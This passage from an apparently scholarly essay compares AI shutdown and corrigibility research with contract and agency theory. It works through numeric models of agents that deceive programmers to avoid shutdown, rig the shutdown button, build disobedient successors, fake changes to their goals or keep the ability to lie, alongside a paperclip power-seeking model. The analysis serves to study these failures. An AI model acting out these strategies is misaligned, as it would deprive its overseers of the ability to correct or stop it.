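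For weakly strategic systems, "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" relies most on Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model. Designers often think of a job as one task when it is several. Fetching coffee, for instance, includes not hurting anyone in the break room. Some tasks are easier to reward than others. A self-driving car's designers can measure speed accurately but have only unreliable measures of whether it cooperates with other drivers.

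Suppose a self-driving car earns one point for each second it saves, and letting another driver merge delays it by three seconds. An unreliable detector of courteous driving gives the car two points on average when it lets someone in. The car won't let the driver merge, because it would lose three points to gain two. If the designers halve the reward for speed, the car loses only 1.5 points by letting the driver in, so it does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that designers should sometimes leave out a reward for something even when they can measure it perfectly well.

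The designers could also keep the reward for speed and double the reward for courtesy. Unlike a risk-averse worker, the car doesn't need compensation for the added risk of a larger bonus on a noisy measure. But a larger reward gives it more reason to set off the detector without being courteous. Holmström and Milgrom's advice may therefore be right for the car, though partly for a reason their model of employees doesn't include.

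Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also propose a partial version of selling the project to the agent, in which designers reward a machine for more of the consequences of its work. A system that tags photographs for a social network could earn or lose points based on the network's advertising revenue, its success in hiring and its press coverage. When Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas, the mistake probably harmed the company on all of these measures, so the broader reward would have penalized it even though nobody had listed it. The reward would still be a proxy, since a company can profit from things that harm its users, and it would be hard to trace a fall in revenue to one bad tag.

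### Lessons for systems that resist correction

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call the implications for strongly strategic AI "more speculative", because nobody knows whether or how such systems will develop. Those implications include what they write about control rights, signaling and renegotiation, the parts of their paper closest to the shutdown problem.

On control rights, they use Aghion and Tirole's distinction between having the right to decide and being able to decide in practice. Suppose a manager can spend 20 to find a project worth 30 to the manager. If a well-informed owner would reject half of such projects, the manager expects only 15 and doesn't look. If the owner stays uninformed, the owner has no grounds for rejecting any project, so the manager looks.

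The same logic suggests that a strategic AI system may learn less, or share less of what it learns, if people know enough to overrule it. But people need information to use an off switch well, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a trade-off that designers will have to consider. They also suggest refining the work on interruptions, because a system's behavior may depend on its estimate of what people know as well as on how often they have intervened.

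Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's discussion of signaling starts from Michael Spence's 1973 model of education. In that model, an employer who cannot observe ability may still identify able applicants by paying more to those with a degree, provided that studying is harder for less able applicants. If the degree raises pay by 20 and costs able applicants 10 and less able ones 30, only the able ones study. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that a misaligned system loses more by being overruled than an aligned one does, because people would change more of what it would otherwise do. A system's willingness to ask for human input might therefore reveal how well aligned it is. They also point out that counting requests is a flawed test, because a misaligned system could ask often about decisions on which it agrees with people and not about the rest. They think a test that considers the content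 of the requests might work, but they don't design one.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss the corrigibility paper under renegotiation, together with their idea of buying out a system. Suppose a system expects 100 from its present reward function and would get only 40 after people correct it. It will accept the correction only in return for something worth at least 60. If it can first find a way to raise the 100 to 130, it will require 90. They say that Soares and colleagues, and Armstrong in a 2015 paper, studied this problem and were not optimistic about building a powerful system that would neither resist nor manipulate changes to its reward. They describe the existing results as mainly theoretical and suggest that a system uncertain about its reward, like the robot in *The Off-Switch Game*, may value correction. They also draw on contract theory to advise designing the first reward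 function with later changes in mind, but they do not give a method for doing so.

### The vase

The lesson that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider most important comes more from legal scholars than from economic models. They illustrate it with an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A robot earns a reward for moving boxes across a room, and one day a vase of water is in its path. The reward function doesn't mention vases, so the robot knocks the vase over. The designers can add a penalty for breaking vases, but they cannot list everything else the robot might damage.

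A person hired to carry the boxes under a contract that pays per box and doesn't mention vases either would walk around the vase. The worker knows that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job, getting a bad reputation or feeling ashamed. Courts and customs add implied terms to the contract, and both parties knew they would when they made the agreement.

A rule against breaking things would not give the robot the same ability. The boxes may contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and then nobody cares about the vase. Or the patients may hold the vase sacred and believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Children understand by about age three that rules can depend on the setting. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose building systems that can predict whether a community would condemn an action and that count the expected condemnation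 against it, rather than programming a particular community's values into a machine. Fines and dismissal are hard to apply to a robot, but people also punish themselves through guilt and shame, and designers might imitate that.

This proposal amounts to a penalty in the reward function, which Soares and colleagues had argued against in 2015. It answers part of their argument, because a penalty based on a community's judgment could cover actions that the programmers never listed. But a system that can predict what people would condemn may also predict what they would fail to notice, and if its goal is wrong, it still has a reason to look for ways around the penalty. The vase example is about a worker who doesn't know what the principal wants in a new situation, while the shutdown problem also includes a system that knows what its principals want and prefers something else.

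The paper contains no equations, but it gets grade 3 because its arguments depend on results from contract theory, including those of Holmström and Milgrom and of Aghion and Tirole.

### Date, discipline or venue

| Work | Where it appeared | Economics in it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | AAAI workshop, 2016 | Gains from trade; Simon on good-enough choices | 0 |
| Orseau and Armstrong | Uncertainty in AI conference, 2016 | None | 0 |
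| Amodei and colleagues | Preprint, 2016 | Goodhart's law, externalities, econometrics | 0 |
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | NeurIPS conference, 2016 | Kerr; Jensen and Meckling; Gibbons | 2 |
| *The Off-Switch Game* | IJCAI conference, 2017 | Kerr; Gibbons; Tirole on incomplete contracts | 2 |
| *Inverse Reward Design* | NeurIPS conference, 2017 | Portfolio choice and financial risk | 0 |
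| Christiano on corrigibility | Online post, 2017 | Not assessed | None given |
| Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield | Preprint, 2018 | Multitask incentives, control rights, signaling, renegotiation | 3 |

The two papers with grade 2 came from Berkeley, while authors at MIRI and Oxford wrote papers with grade 0. Publication date explains little of this difference. The papers on interruptions, accidents and the cooperative game all came out around June 2016, and their grades are 0, 0 and 2 respectively. The Berkeley group later revised the cooperative game paper, so it may have added the passage on economics after the first version. But the grades do not rise steadily with time. Bostrom cited a textbook on incentives in 2014, and *Inverse Reward Design*, from November 2017, gets grade 0.

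Venue does not explain which papers cited economics either. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted one paper with grade 2 and one with grade 0. MIRI's researchers published their papers on corrigibility and convergent goals at workshops and cited no economics, but Orseau and Armstrong cited none in their main conference paper either. Lack of space was not the obstacle, since the paper on the cooperative game discusses principal-agent models in two short paragraphs, and the conference version of *The Off-Switch Game* still cites Kerr and Gibbons.

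Neither discipline nor university distinguishes the grade 0 papers from the grade 2 papers. The four people who wrote the grade 2 papers were all computer scientists. Benson-Tilsen was affiliated with both Berkeley and MIRI, and Christiano was at Berkeley when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

The role of the human in the model fits the grades better. In both papers with grade 2, the human is a second player whose choices depend on what the robot does. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model only one decision-maker. Orseau and Armstrong's operator interrupts according to a fixed rule, and the designer in *Inverse Reward Design* finishes work before the robot begins to reason. A researcher who models two decision-makers and asks how one can rely on the other has nearly described a principal and an agent, so the comparison with economics is easy to notice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues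 point out that if they replace the human's choice in *The Off-Switch Game* with fixed probabilities, they get results like the indifference that Soares and colleagues had found. With so few papers, this explanation is only a plausible guess.

An author's academic discipline may matter more for reaching grade 3. The Berkeley computer scientists had cited the economics twice, each time explaining in a few sentences why their problem was different. Hadfield-Menell used results from economics in detail only when he wrote with someone trained in the field.

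## How the shutdown mathematics compares with contract models

A critic has to match one proof with another to show that corrigibility researchers rederived an economic result. The main candidates for comparison are utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues analyzed in 2015, and the off-switch game of 2016. An economic result is an exact precedent if the same condition on payoffs leads to the same behavior, and a close relative if similar behavior follows for a different reason. A corrigibility result is new if economics has neither an exact precedent nor a close relative for it.

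### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues model an agent that acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, and then acts again. The programmers have one utility function for ordinary work, N, which may contain mistakes, and another, S, which rewards shutting down. The obvious way to combine them is to give the agent N if nobody presses the button and S if someone does.

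The reward for shutting down is difficult to set. Suppose ordinary work is worth 100 to the agent, shutting down is worth *c*, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. By deceiving them, the agent can lower that probability to 0.1, but this reduces the value of its work to 95. Honesty is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5*c* and deception is worth 0.9 × 95 + 0.1*c*, so the agent deceives them if *c* is below 88.75. If it can instead raise the probability to 0.9 with the same reduction, it does so when *c* is above 101.25. If manipulation reduces the value of work by 1 instead of 5, the agent has no incentive to manipulate only when *c* is between 97.75 and 100.25. The smaller the reduction, the closer *c* has to be to 100.

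Soares and colleagues prove both halves of this in general. They add that indifference at the start is not enough, because an agent that wins a lottery can suddenly achieve more by continuing and so gains a reason to block the button. They therefore use a variation on Armstrong's technique, in which a correcting term *f* depends on the agent's first action *a*:

- if nobody presses the button, U = N;
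- if someone presses it, U = S + *f*(*a*);
- *f*(*a*) = E[N | no press, *a*] − E[S | press, *a*].

Here E[N | no press, *a*] is the average value of N when the agent takes action *a* and nobody presses the button. After a press, the agent expects E[S | press, *a*] + *f*(*a*). Substituting for *f*(*a*) reduces this to E[N | no press, *a*], which is also what the agent expects without a press. Its expected score therefore doesn't depend on the probability of a press, and it will give up nothing to change that probability. It still shuts down when told to, because *f*(*a*) is fixed by the time it sees the button pressed, and it can then improve its score only by doing what S rewards.

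### The correcting term as severance pay

A company can make a manager indifferent to dismissal in a similar way. If she expects 100 from staying in her job and 20 after dismissal, the company can offer her a severance payment of 80. Like *f*, the payment is the value she expects if she stays minus the value she expects if she is dismissed.

One such payment is the golden parachute, which an executive receives after losing a job in a takeover. In *On the Importance of Golden Parachutes*, Fich, Tran and Walkling (2010) examined 851 takeover bids from 1999 to 2007. They warned that a parachute too small compared with the executive's other gains and losses could produce "unyielding resistance", while one too large could produce "a rush to sale."

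The economics of land contains an exact precedent for the first two theorems of Soares and colleagues. Miceli and Segerson's *Regulatory Takings* (2011) reviews models of how much a government should pay when it takes private land for public use. In one, the government takes land only if it is worth more in public use, so an owner can make a taking less likely by improving the property. An owner who expects too little compensation invests too much, to keep the land, and one who expects too much invests too little, to lose it. Both incentives disappear when compensation equals the land's value, a result Miceli and Segerson credit to a 1991 paper by Miceli. They also note that, in practice, an owner who expects no compensation may cut down timber before anyone can declare it a protected habitat, or hide the fact that an endangered species lives there.

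### A manager who will not protect the board's power

Because the agent expects E[N | no press, *a*] in either case, it chooses its first action exactly as if nobody will press the button. This causes a failure that Soares and colleagues found especially hard to fix.

Suppose our manager can spend 1 to maintain the arrangements that let the board dismiss her cleanly. Without them, dismissal would be a disaster, which she rates at −400 instead of 20. If she spends the 1, she expects 99 from staying and 99 after dismissal (20 plus a correction of 79). If she doesn't, she expects 100 from staying and 100 after dismissal (−400 plus a correction of 500). She will therefore not spend even 1 to keep the board able to dismiss her, because the correction makes up for all the damage she causes.

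Economists who study contract law call this overreliance. Eisenberg and McDonnell (2002), in *Expectation Damages and the Theory of Overreliance*, trace the theory to a 1980 article by Steven Shavell and explain it with a textbook example. Yvonne, a restaurant owner, hires Xavier to finish a new building by September 1. She has to order food before she knows whether he will finish on time. If he is late, he must by law pay her the difference between what she would have earned and what she does earn.

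Suppose that, after Yvonne pays for the food, a small order leaves her with 100 if the building is on time and 60 if it is late. A large order leaves her with 110 or 10. Xavier will be late with probability 0.2, so the small order is worth 92 on average and the large one 90, which makes the small order better for the two of them together. But if Xavier is late, he would owe her 40 after a small order and 100 after a large one. Yvonne therefore gets 100 from the small order and 110 from the large one whether or not he is late, so she places the large order.

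In general, let R(*y*) be her revenue if the building is on time and L(*y*) her revenue if it is late, when she spends *y* on food. Xavier's damages are R(*y*) − L(*y*), which has the same form as *f*. If he finishes on time with probability *p* and charges K, her expected income is

*p*R(*y*) + (1 − *p*)[L(*y*) + R(*y*) − L(*y*)] − K − *y* = R(*y*) − K − *y*.

Both the probability of delay and her revenue after a delay cancel out. The corresponding terms also cancel in the proof by Soares and colleagues, which came 35 years after Shavell's article. This is the closest match between the two literatures. It comes from the economics of damages, whereas the critics of AI safety research had pointed to moral hazard in employment and to adverse selection.

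Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, reached the related conclusion that if owners cannot influence which land the government takes, full compensation is inefficient and paying nothing is efficient. Paying nothing would not help programmers, because an advanced agent may be able to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed, and without compensation it would have a reason to do so.

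Eisenberg and McDonnell argue that overreliance is uncommon in practice because it usually cannot occur, and that even where it can, damages do not fully insure the injured party. This is a good objection to applying the model to restaurants, but it does not apply to utility indifference. The correcting term compensates the agent completely by definition, so the idealized model fits the agent better than it fits Yvonne.

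### Bad news and the button

Soares and colleagues illustrate a second failure with a coin toss. Heads is worth 10 to the agent under N and tails is worth nothing, so an agent that only watches expects 5. Suppose it can instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the average value of N without a press rises to 10. The correcting term also gives the agent 10 after tails, so it builds the arm and expects 10, although the arm has no effect on the coin. An agent that cannot reach the button might commit itself to doing damage after bad news, so that the programmers press the button.

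A manager could exploit severance pay in the same way if the company set it equal to her average pay in the years when she keeps her job. She would arrange for the board to dismiss her after any bad year, so that only good years counted toward the average.

Economic models of severance also produce managers who leave after bad news, but in those models the payment is meant to make them leave. In *Incentives for CEOs to Exit* (Inderst and Mueller 2005), a chief executive privately learns how well the company's strategy is likely to work. If the news is bad, the owners would do better to replace the executive or shut the company down, but the executive wants to stay. Honesty is worthwhile for the executive if severance pay is at least as much as they expect to gain by staying. Inderst and Mueller show that the owners should pay a continuing executive partly in stock options, which are worth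 little when the company does badly. If an executive with bad news expects 30 from shares but only 5 from options, severance of 5 is enough instead of 30.

In the economic model, the severance payment is fixed, because if it varied with the executive's private news, the executive would report whatever paid most. In the coin toss, an executive who has a fixed payment of 5 and leaves after tails gets 10 half the time and 5 the other half, or 7.5 on average. The agent with the correcting term gets 10, because its plan to leave after tails raises the payment. The two models are therefore closely related, but the economic one explains only why an agent would leave after bad news, not why it would behave as if leaving could prevent the bad news.

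Contract law avoids this problem by setting damages to put the injured party where she would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If the coin landed tails, she would have had nothing anyway, so she gets nothing and the arm is useless. Soares and colleagues suggested that this kind of counterfactual reasoning might remove the failure, but left the details to future work. Programmers would have to define the right counterfactual for a machine in advance, whereas a court considers a single broken promise after the event.

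### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a different kind of agent, a robot that tries to satisfy a human's preferences but isn't sure what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 3.2 = 2.8 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who knows the value will allow the action only when it is good, so deferring to the human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot gains 3.2 by deferring, which is the average harm the human prevents.

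If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 8 = 6 − 9.2*e*.

This is more than 2.8 only while *e* is below about 0.35. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.95, acting is worth 9.1 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 9.9*e*, so it defers only while *e* is below about 0.04. A robot that is certain will override a human who makes any mistakes. That is sometimes the right behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger an off switch.

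They also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's corrections depend on the action's value, and the second is what it would lose if they were random. A robot with little uncertainty has a small σ², so it has little to gain.

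Adding uncertainty to make a robot defer can make its decisions worse. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.95 that the action is good, and the human errs 10 percent of the time. Acting is worth 9.1 and deferring 8.51. If the designers make the robot believe the probability is only 0.6, it will defer and lose an average of 0.59 per decision. The robot may also have other ways to learn. If it can disable the switch, give up 1 to find out the action's value, and then act only when the action is good, it expects 5. It will then defer only to a human who errs less than about 11 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their model.

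*The Off-Switch Game* calls its reasoning about a perfect human "exactly analogous" to the theorem that information never has negative expected value. A robot that can defer to such a human is like a doctor who can order a free and accurate test before operating. The central result's precedent is therefore in the theory of individual decisions rather than contract theory. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the model using John Harsanyi's approach, in which Nature draws the action's value and only the human sees it. Private information of this kind is standard in contract theory.

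The game has no conflict of interest, but a small one can be added by giving the robot a private benefit *k* whenever it acts. Acting at once is then worth 2.8 + *k* to the robot and deferring to a perfect human is worth 6 + 0.6*k*, so it defers only if *k* is below 8, the size of the harm it might do. Soares and colleagues had a related worry about uncertainty. They imagined a system whose programmers tell it to maximize people's inner satisfaction and expect it to stop when they complain. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because its uncertainty is about how to reach the wrong goal.

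### Delegation and authority

In the off-switch game, the robot has to decide whether to leave a choice to a human who knows more but may choose badly. The central question in economic models of delegation is whether a boss should leave a choice to a subordinate, who usually knows more. The off-switch game reverses these roles by giving the robot the power to decide. The threshold of 0.35 is therefore closely related to the economists' results, although the boss's main concern is the subordinate's bias rather than mistakes.

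The model of Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, is closer in one respect. A boss who knows enough picks her favorite project, and one who doesn't approves whatever the subordinate proposes. If she is informed with probability *Q* and he is informed with probability *q*, her expected profit before the cost of learning is

*Q*B + (1 − *Q*)*q*αB,

where B is the profit from her favorite project and αB is what she can expect from his. The off-switch game has the same structure if the human is sometimes ignorant. Suppose she knows the action's value with probability *Q* and otherwise knows only that it averages 2.8. When ignorant she approves it, so deferring is worth 6*Q* + 2.8(1 − *Q*). At *Q* = 0 this is exactly what the robot gets by acting alone. The robot has no reason to disable the switch, but only because the human never uses it. In Aghion and Tirole's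 terms, she has formal authority without real authority.

The two models differ in whether the agent wants the principal to be well informed. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate gets a benefit *b* from his favorite project and β*b* on average from hers. When she is informed, she chooses for herself, and he gets β*b* instead of the *qb* he could have expected from getting his own way. He therefore shares information that helps her investigate only if β is greater than *q*. With *b* = 10, *q* = 0.7 and β = 0.5, every increase of 0.1 in her chance of being informed loses him 0.2, so he keeps quiet. At β = 0.9 he gains 0.2, so he has a reason to speak. The off-switch robot shares the human's goals, which corresponds to β = 1, so it always wants her to know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest reading the game partly as a model of this incentive to share information.

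*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the robot and the human different information and shows that the robot may defer less when the human learns more, even though they share the same goals. Suppose an assistant wants to delete files of two equally common kinds, and cannot tell the human which kind it has found. Deleting the first kind is always worth 1. Deleting the second is worth 5 if last night's backup worked and −3 if it failed, which are equally likely. A human who knows nothing about the backup approves every request, since deleting either kind is worth 1 on average, and the assistant loses nothing by always asking.

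If the human can now see whether the backup worked, her best rule is to approve requests when it did and refuse them when it failed. Asking about the second kind of file is then worth 2.5. Asking about the first kind is worth only 0.5, because she refuses half the time, so the assistant deletes those files without asking. The average result improves from 1 to 1.75, although the assistant now bypasses her in half the cases. Unlike the loss of initiative in Aghion and Tirole's model, this bypassing comes from poor communication rather than differing interests, so the example is closer to the theory of teams.

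Aghion and Tirole also describe something like a shutdown button. Under "contingent delegation", the subordinate can start a project without approval, and the boss can stop it later at a cost, which may include a golden parachute. If stopping costs 5 and the better project is worth either 3 or 12 to her, she intervenes only when it is worth 12. But the subordinate cannot take this power away from her. He chooses how hard to work and what to reveal, while the agent in the off-switch game chooses whether to leave the switch working.

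### Obedience in successor agents

Soares and colleagues test whether obedience passes to new systems by imagining an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a construction site. Suppose that making the machines stop safely when someone presses the button lowers the value of ordinary work from 100 to 99. After a press, the outcome is worth 20 under S if the machines obey and −480 if they don't. With the correcting term, the agent expects 99 if it builds obedient machines and 100 if it builds disobedient ones, so it builds disobedient ones. This is another case of overreliance, like the example of Yvonne's food. Armstrong's own version of the technique avoids this failure, but it still leads agents to act as if they held false beliefs and to accept bad gambles.

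A different remedy comes from the economics of land. Miceli and Segerson explain that compensation should be a lump sum equal to what the land would be worth if the owner had invested the efficient amount, so the owner can't increase it by investing more. For the construction agent, the equivalent is to fix the correction at 99 − 20 = 79, whatever the agent builds. Obedient machines are then worth 99 whether or not the programmers press the button. If the programmers press it with probability 0.1, disobedient machines are worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−480 + 79) = 49.9, so the agent builds obedient ones.

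This remedy brings back the problem of the lottery. If ordinary work unexpectedly becomes worth 200, shutting down is still worth only 99, and the agent has a strong reason to block the button. Adjusting the correction to the agent's circumstances would protect the agent from the consequences of its own choices, but a fixed correction soon becomes the wrong size. To set a lump sum, a programmer would also have to know in advance how well a properly behaved agent could expect to do. The economics thus explains the failure and offers a partial repair, but does not solve the shutdown problem.

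Soares and colleagues left open how much an agent should spend on keeping its successors obedient. They rejected "at all costs", since such an agent might waste enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. In the restaurant model, the efficient rule weights each loss by its probability. Obedient machinery prevents a loss of 500 with probability 0.1, an average benefit of 50. The agent gives up ordinary work only in the nine cases out of ten without a press, so it should sacrifice up to about 55 in each of those cases. But this rule assumes that the programmers have measured N and S correctly on a common scale. It also gives little protection if the agent thinks a press is very unlikely, and an agent with a serious flaw may be wrong about that too.

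The requirement that successors obey has no close match in these economic models. Managers hire people who already have their own preferences, and the board can usually dismiss those people without the manager's help. Aghion and Tirole consider a boss who delegates to a middleman with goals between hers and her subordinates', but she has to find someone who already has those goals. An AI system that writes its successor's code, however, may be able to choose whether the successor wants to obey.

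| Result in corrigibility research | Nearest result elsewhere | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| An agent resists shutdown if the payoff is too low and seeks it if too high | Owners avoid or attract the taking of their land (Miceli, 1991) | Exact precedent |
| An indifferent agent acts as if nobody will press the button | Overreliance on a promise (Shavell, 1980) | Exact precedent |
| It spends nothing to keep itself or its successors obedient | Overreliance on a promise (Shavell, 1980) | Exact precedent |
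| It gets itself shut down after bad news | Severance for executives with private news (Inderst and Mueller) | Close relative |
| An uncertain robot defers to a perfect human | Information never has negative expected value | Exact precedent, in decision theory |
| It defers to a fallible human only if errors are rare enough | Delegation to an informed but biased subordinate | Close relative |
| It may defer less to a better-informed human | Theory of teams; loss of initiative (Aghion and Tirole) | Close relative |
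| An agent must want its successors to obey | None of the models of managers or owners | New |

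## When economists joined the discussion

An economist who knew the theory of overreliance could have explained in 2015 why an indifferent agent won't maintain its own shutdown button, but none appears to have done so. Several economists had been writing about AI for years, mostly about growth, jobs and markets. Far fewer worked on how to control an AI system, and they started later.

### Growth and markets before control

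Robin Hanson was among the earliest economists to join the discussion. In 2008 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts, which MIRI republished as a book in 2013. They disagreed mainly about whether one AI system could improve itself fast enough to overtake everyone else, as Yudkowsky feared, or whether progress would spread across many competing projects. The answer matters for control, but the debate was about growth and competition. Hanson did not raise his challenge based on agency theory until 2019. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, published *Singularity Rising*, a popular book about the effects of much greater intelligence, in 2012.

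In July 2015, *Science* published a survey of economic reasoning and AI by David Parkes and Michael Wellman. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's David Parkes on artificial intelligence and economic reasoning* identifies both men as computer scientists, so the survey doesn't show economists joining the discussion. Their subject was also closer to markets than to control. In an interview with Burrows (2015), *How artificial intelligence is changing economic theory*, Parkes described advertising auctions in which software agents reveal what their owners will pay, and a program that learns which house a buyer wants by asking the buyer to compare pairs. He did warn that a car told to reach the city as fast as possible might run red lights after estimating its chance of being caught. That goal is badly specified, but Parkes did not discuss whether the car would let anyone correct it.

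Two months later Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether information technology would soon cause growth in output to accelerate sharply. In September 2017 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network of academic economists, held a conference on AI. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, a chapter from that conference, treated AI as an aid to decision-making. Joshua Gans was already working on a very different paper.

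### Gans and the paperclip problem

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, came to the subject through Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* he read before commenting on a talk by Bostrom at a Toronto machine learning conference in December 2015. A few days later, in *Of Homo Economicus and Superintelligence*, he wrote that economists would find the book familiar because it was basically about regulation and its unintended consequences. He didn't mention contracts. He drew his proposals from general equilibrium theory, which studies how many self-interested agents constrain one another through markets. He suggested preventing AI systems from owning physical property or using violence, and finding ways for them to police each other.

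By November 2017 Gans had noticed the connection with agency theory. In a Digitopoly blog post, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), he wrote that the problem was definitely a principal-agent one, and that this worried him as an economist because aligning incentives is hard in such cases. In the accompanying paper, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017), he was less hopeful about agency theory than the critics of AI safety research were. He wrote that economists' tools for the principal-agent problem are "ill-equipped" for superintelligence because they are imperfect and cannot eliminate large-scale risks. Gans had thus independently accepted part of the defense of the early corrigibility papers, though he asserted the point in a few sentences and did not analyze any contract.

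Gans instead used a model by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein in which stronger agents take what weaker ones have. His AI system's goal is to make paperclips, and it has to spend resources to become powerful. Suppose people own 100 units in total, spread evenly from the weakest person to the strongest. If the system becomes strong enough to overpower a fraction *y* of them, it takes 100*y*. If that much power costs 40*y*², each increase in *y* brings in more than it costs, so the system takes all 100 units, spends 40 and keeps 60. If power costs 100*y*², the system does best at *y* = 0.5, where it takes 50 and spends 25. Whether the catastrophe happens therefore depends on how quickly the cost of power rises.

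Gans then assumed that a system such as the paperclip maker can gain power only by switching on a second system that specializes in acquiring it. The second system would be stronger and would take the resources for itself, so the paperclip maker leaves it off. Gans concluded that a superintelligence would regulate itself, because it cannot control its own creations any more than people can control it.

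Gans, an economist, considered successor systems, as Soares and colleagues had, but reached a more comforting result because his system can't choose its successor's goals. He acknowledged that the argument fails if a system can improve itself directly while keeping its goals, and said researchers should concentrate on whether that is possible. The result also depends on the paperclip-making system having something to lose. If people are about to shut it down anyway, even a slim chance that a powerful successor will make some paperclips may be worth taking.

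Gans cited *The Off-Switch Game* but not the corrigibility paper. He objected that a robot which shares its owner's interests leaves the off switch alone only because there is no conflict, and so no control problem. He also cited an early manuscript of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, and thanked both for comments. Gillian Hadfield, who trained in law and economics, came to the subject by working with a computer scientist who already studied off switches. By late 2017, two economists who knew each other's work had written about control, and they disagreed about whether contract theory was useful for studying it.

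Few other economists followed. In June 2018, Gans wrote in *AI and the paperclip problem* that the ideas behind losing control of AI were "profoundly economic" but that economists had not paid much attention to them. EconPapers, a database of economic research, lists only three citations of the NBER version of his paper, Gans (2018).

### An agent that changes its own goals

Miller returned to the subject with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the mathematician Olle Häggström in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). They questioned the assumption that an AI system will protect its goals from change. Like Bostrom in 2012, they argued that a machine might change its goals to make a promise credible.

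Suppose a paperclip maker could produce 100 paperclips, but its programmers will shut it down with probability 0.9 because they don't trust it. Its expected output is 10. If it visibly changes its utility function so that it also cares about the programmers, it will produce only 50 when left running, but the chance of a shutdown falls to 0.1. Its expected output rises to 45, so the change is worthwhile even by its original utility function. A promise alone would not work, because the programmers know that the system would break it once they could no longer shut it down.

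Miller and colleagues limited this result to cases where the programmers can see at least part of the utility function and the system still needs their goodwill. A system much more powerful than everyone around it would have no reason to change, and a weaker one would prefer to fake the change or hide a mechanism that later restores its old goals.

They also showed why a system may have an incentive to stay able to lie, which matters for corrigibility because Soares and colleagues wanted a system that doesn't deceive its programmers. Suppose a system is defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If an attacker knows the castle is strong, it will leave it alone, and if it knows the castle is weak, it will destroy it and the defender will lose 100. If the attacker can't tell, it will only raid the fields, and the defender will lose 10. An honest defender would announce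 that a strong castle is strong, so its silence would reveal a weak one, and it would lose 50 on average. A defender known to lie reveals nothing, so it always loses 10, even though the attacker isn't fooled.

The paper draws on Omohundro and Bostrom but cites neither the corrigibility paper nor any work on contracts. Its argument about credible promises would be familiar to an economist who studies commitment, so here an economist also wrote about AI without citing the most closely related economics.

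### Whose goals, and which economic tools

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Avital Balwit, then at Oxford, published *Aligned with Whom?* in 2022. They distinguished direct alignment, in which an AI system serves its operator, from social alignment, in which it serves everyone it affects. In one example, a developer removes race from the data used to screen job applications, but the system infers it from names and addresses. This is a failure of direct alignment because the developer wanted to avoid bias. In another, a developer learns that a recommendation system is increasing political polarization but keeps it running because it attracts users. That system does what its operator wants but harms other people.

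The economists wanted laws, taxes and social norms, including norms that apply directly to AI systems, to deal with the costs these systems impose on people other than their operators. Their analysis doesn't cover shutdown, but the distinction between obeying an operator and avoiding harm to others matters for it, because a system that always obeys its operator could be perfectly corrigible and still harm everyone else.

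Korinek and Balwit also distinguished finding incentives for an agent from designing its goals, but they argued in a footnote that the two problems are more similar than they seem. Employers who pay bonuses are working around a part of their employees that they can't reprogram, and programmers often have to work around software they can't change. People also try to reprogram each other, as when parents teach values to their children. On this view, hiring and designing differ in how much control the principal has over the agent's goals.

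The paper cites Jensen and Meckling, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Christiano, but not the corrigibility paper or *The Off-Switch Game*. Its acknowledgments include Alexis Carlier, who had consulted contract theorists about AI two years earlier, and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. The two fields were therefore in closer personal contact than the reference list shows.

Wim Naudé, an economist at RWTH Aachen University, repeated Gans's complaint five years later in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2023), writing that economists had "so far contributed little" to alignment. He saw three topics they could work on: the instrumental goals Omohundro had described, systems that alter or cheat their own utility functions, and coordination among many agents. He discussed the principal-agent problem as part of coordination, citing a 1983 article by Grossman and Hart. He pointed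 out that someone who uses an AI system may face two agents, the system and the company that provides it, and may have less information than either.

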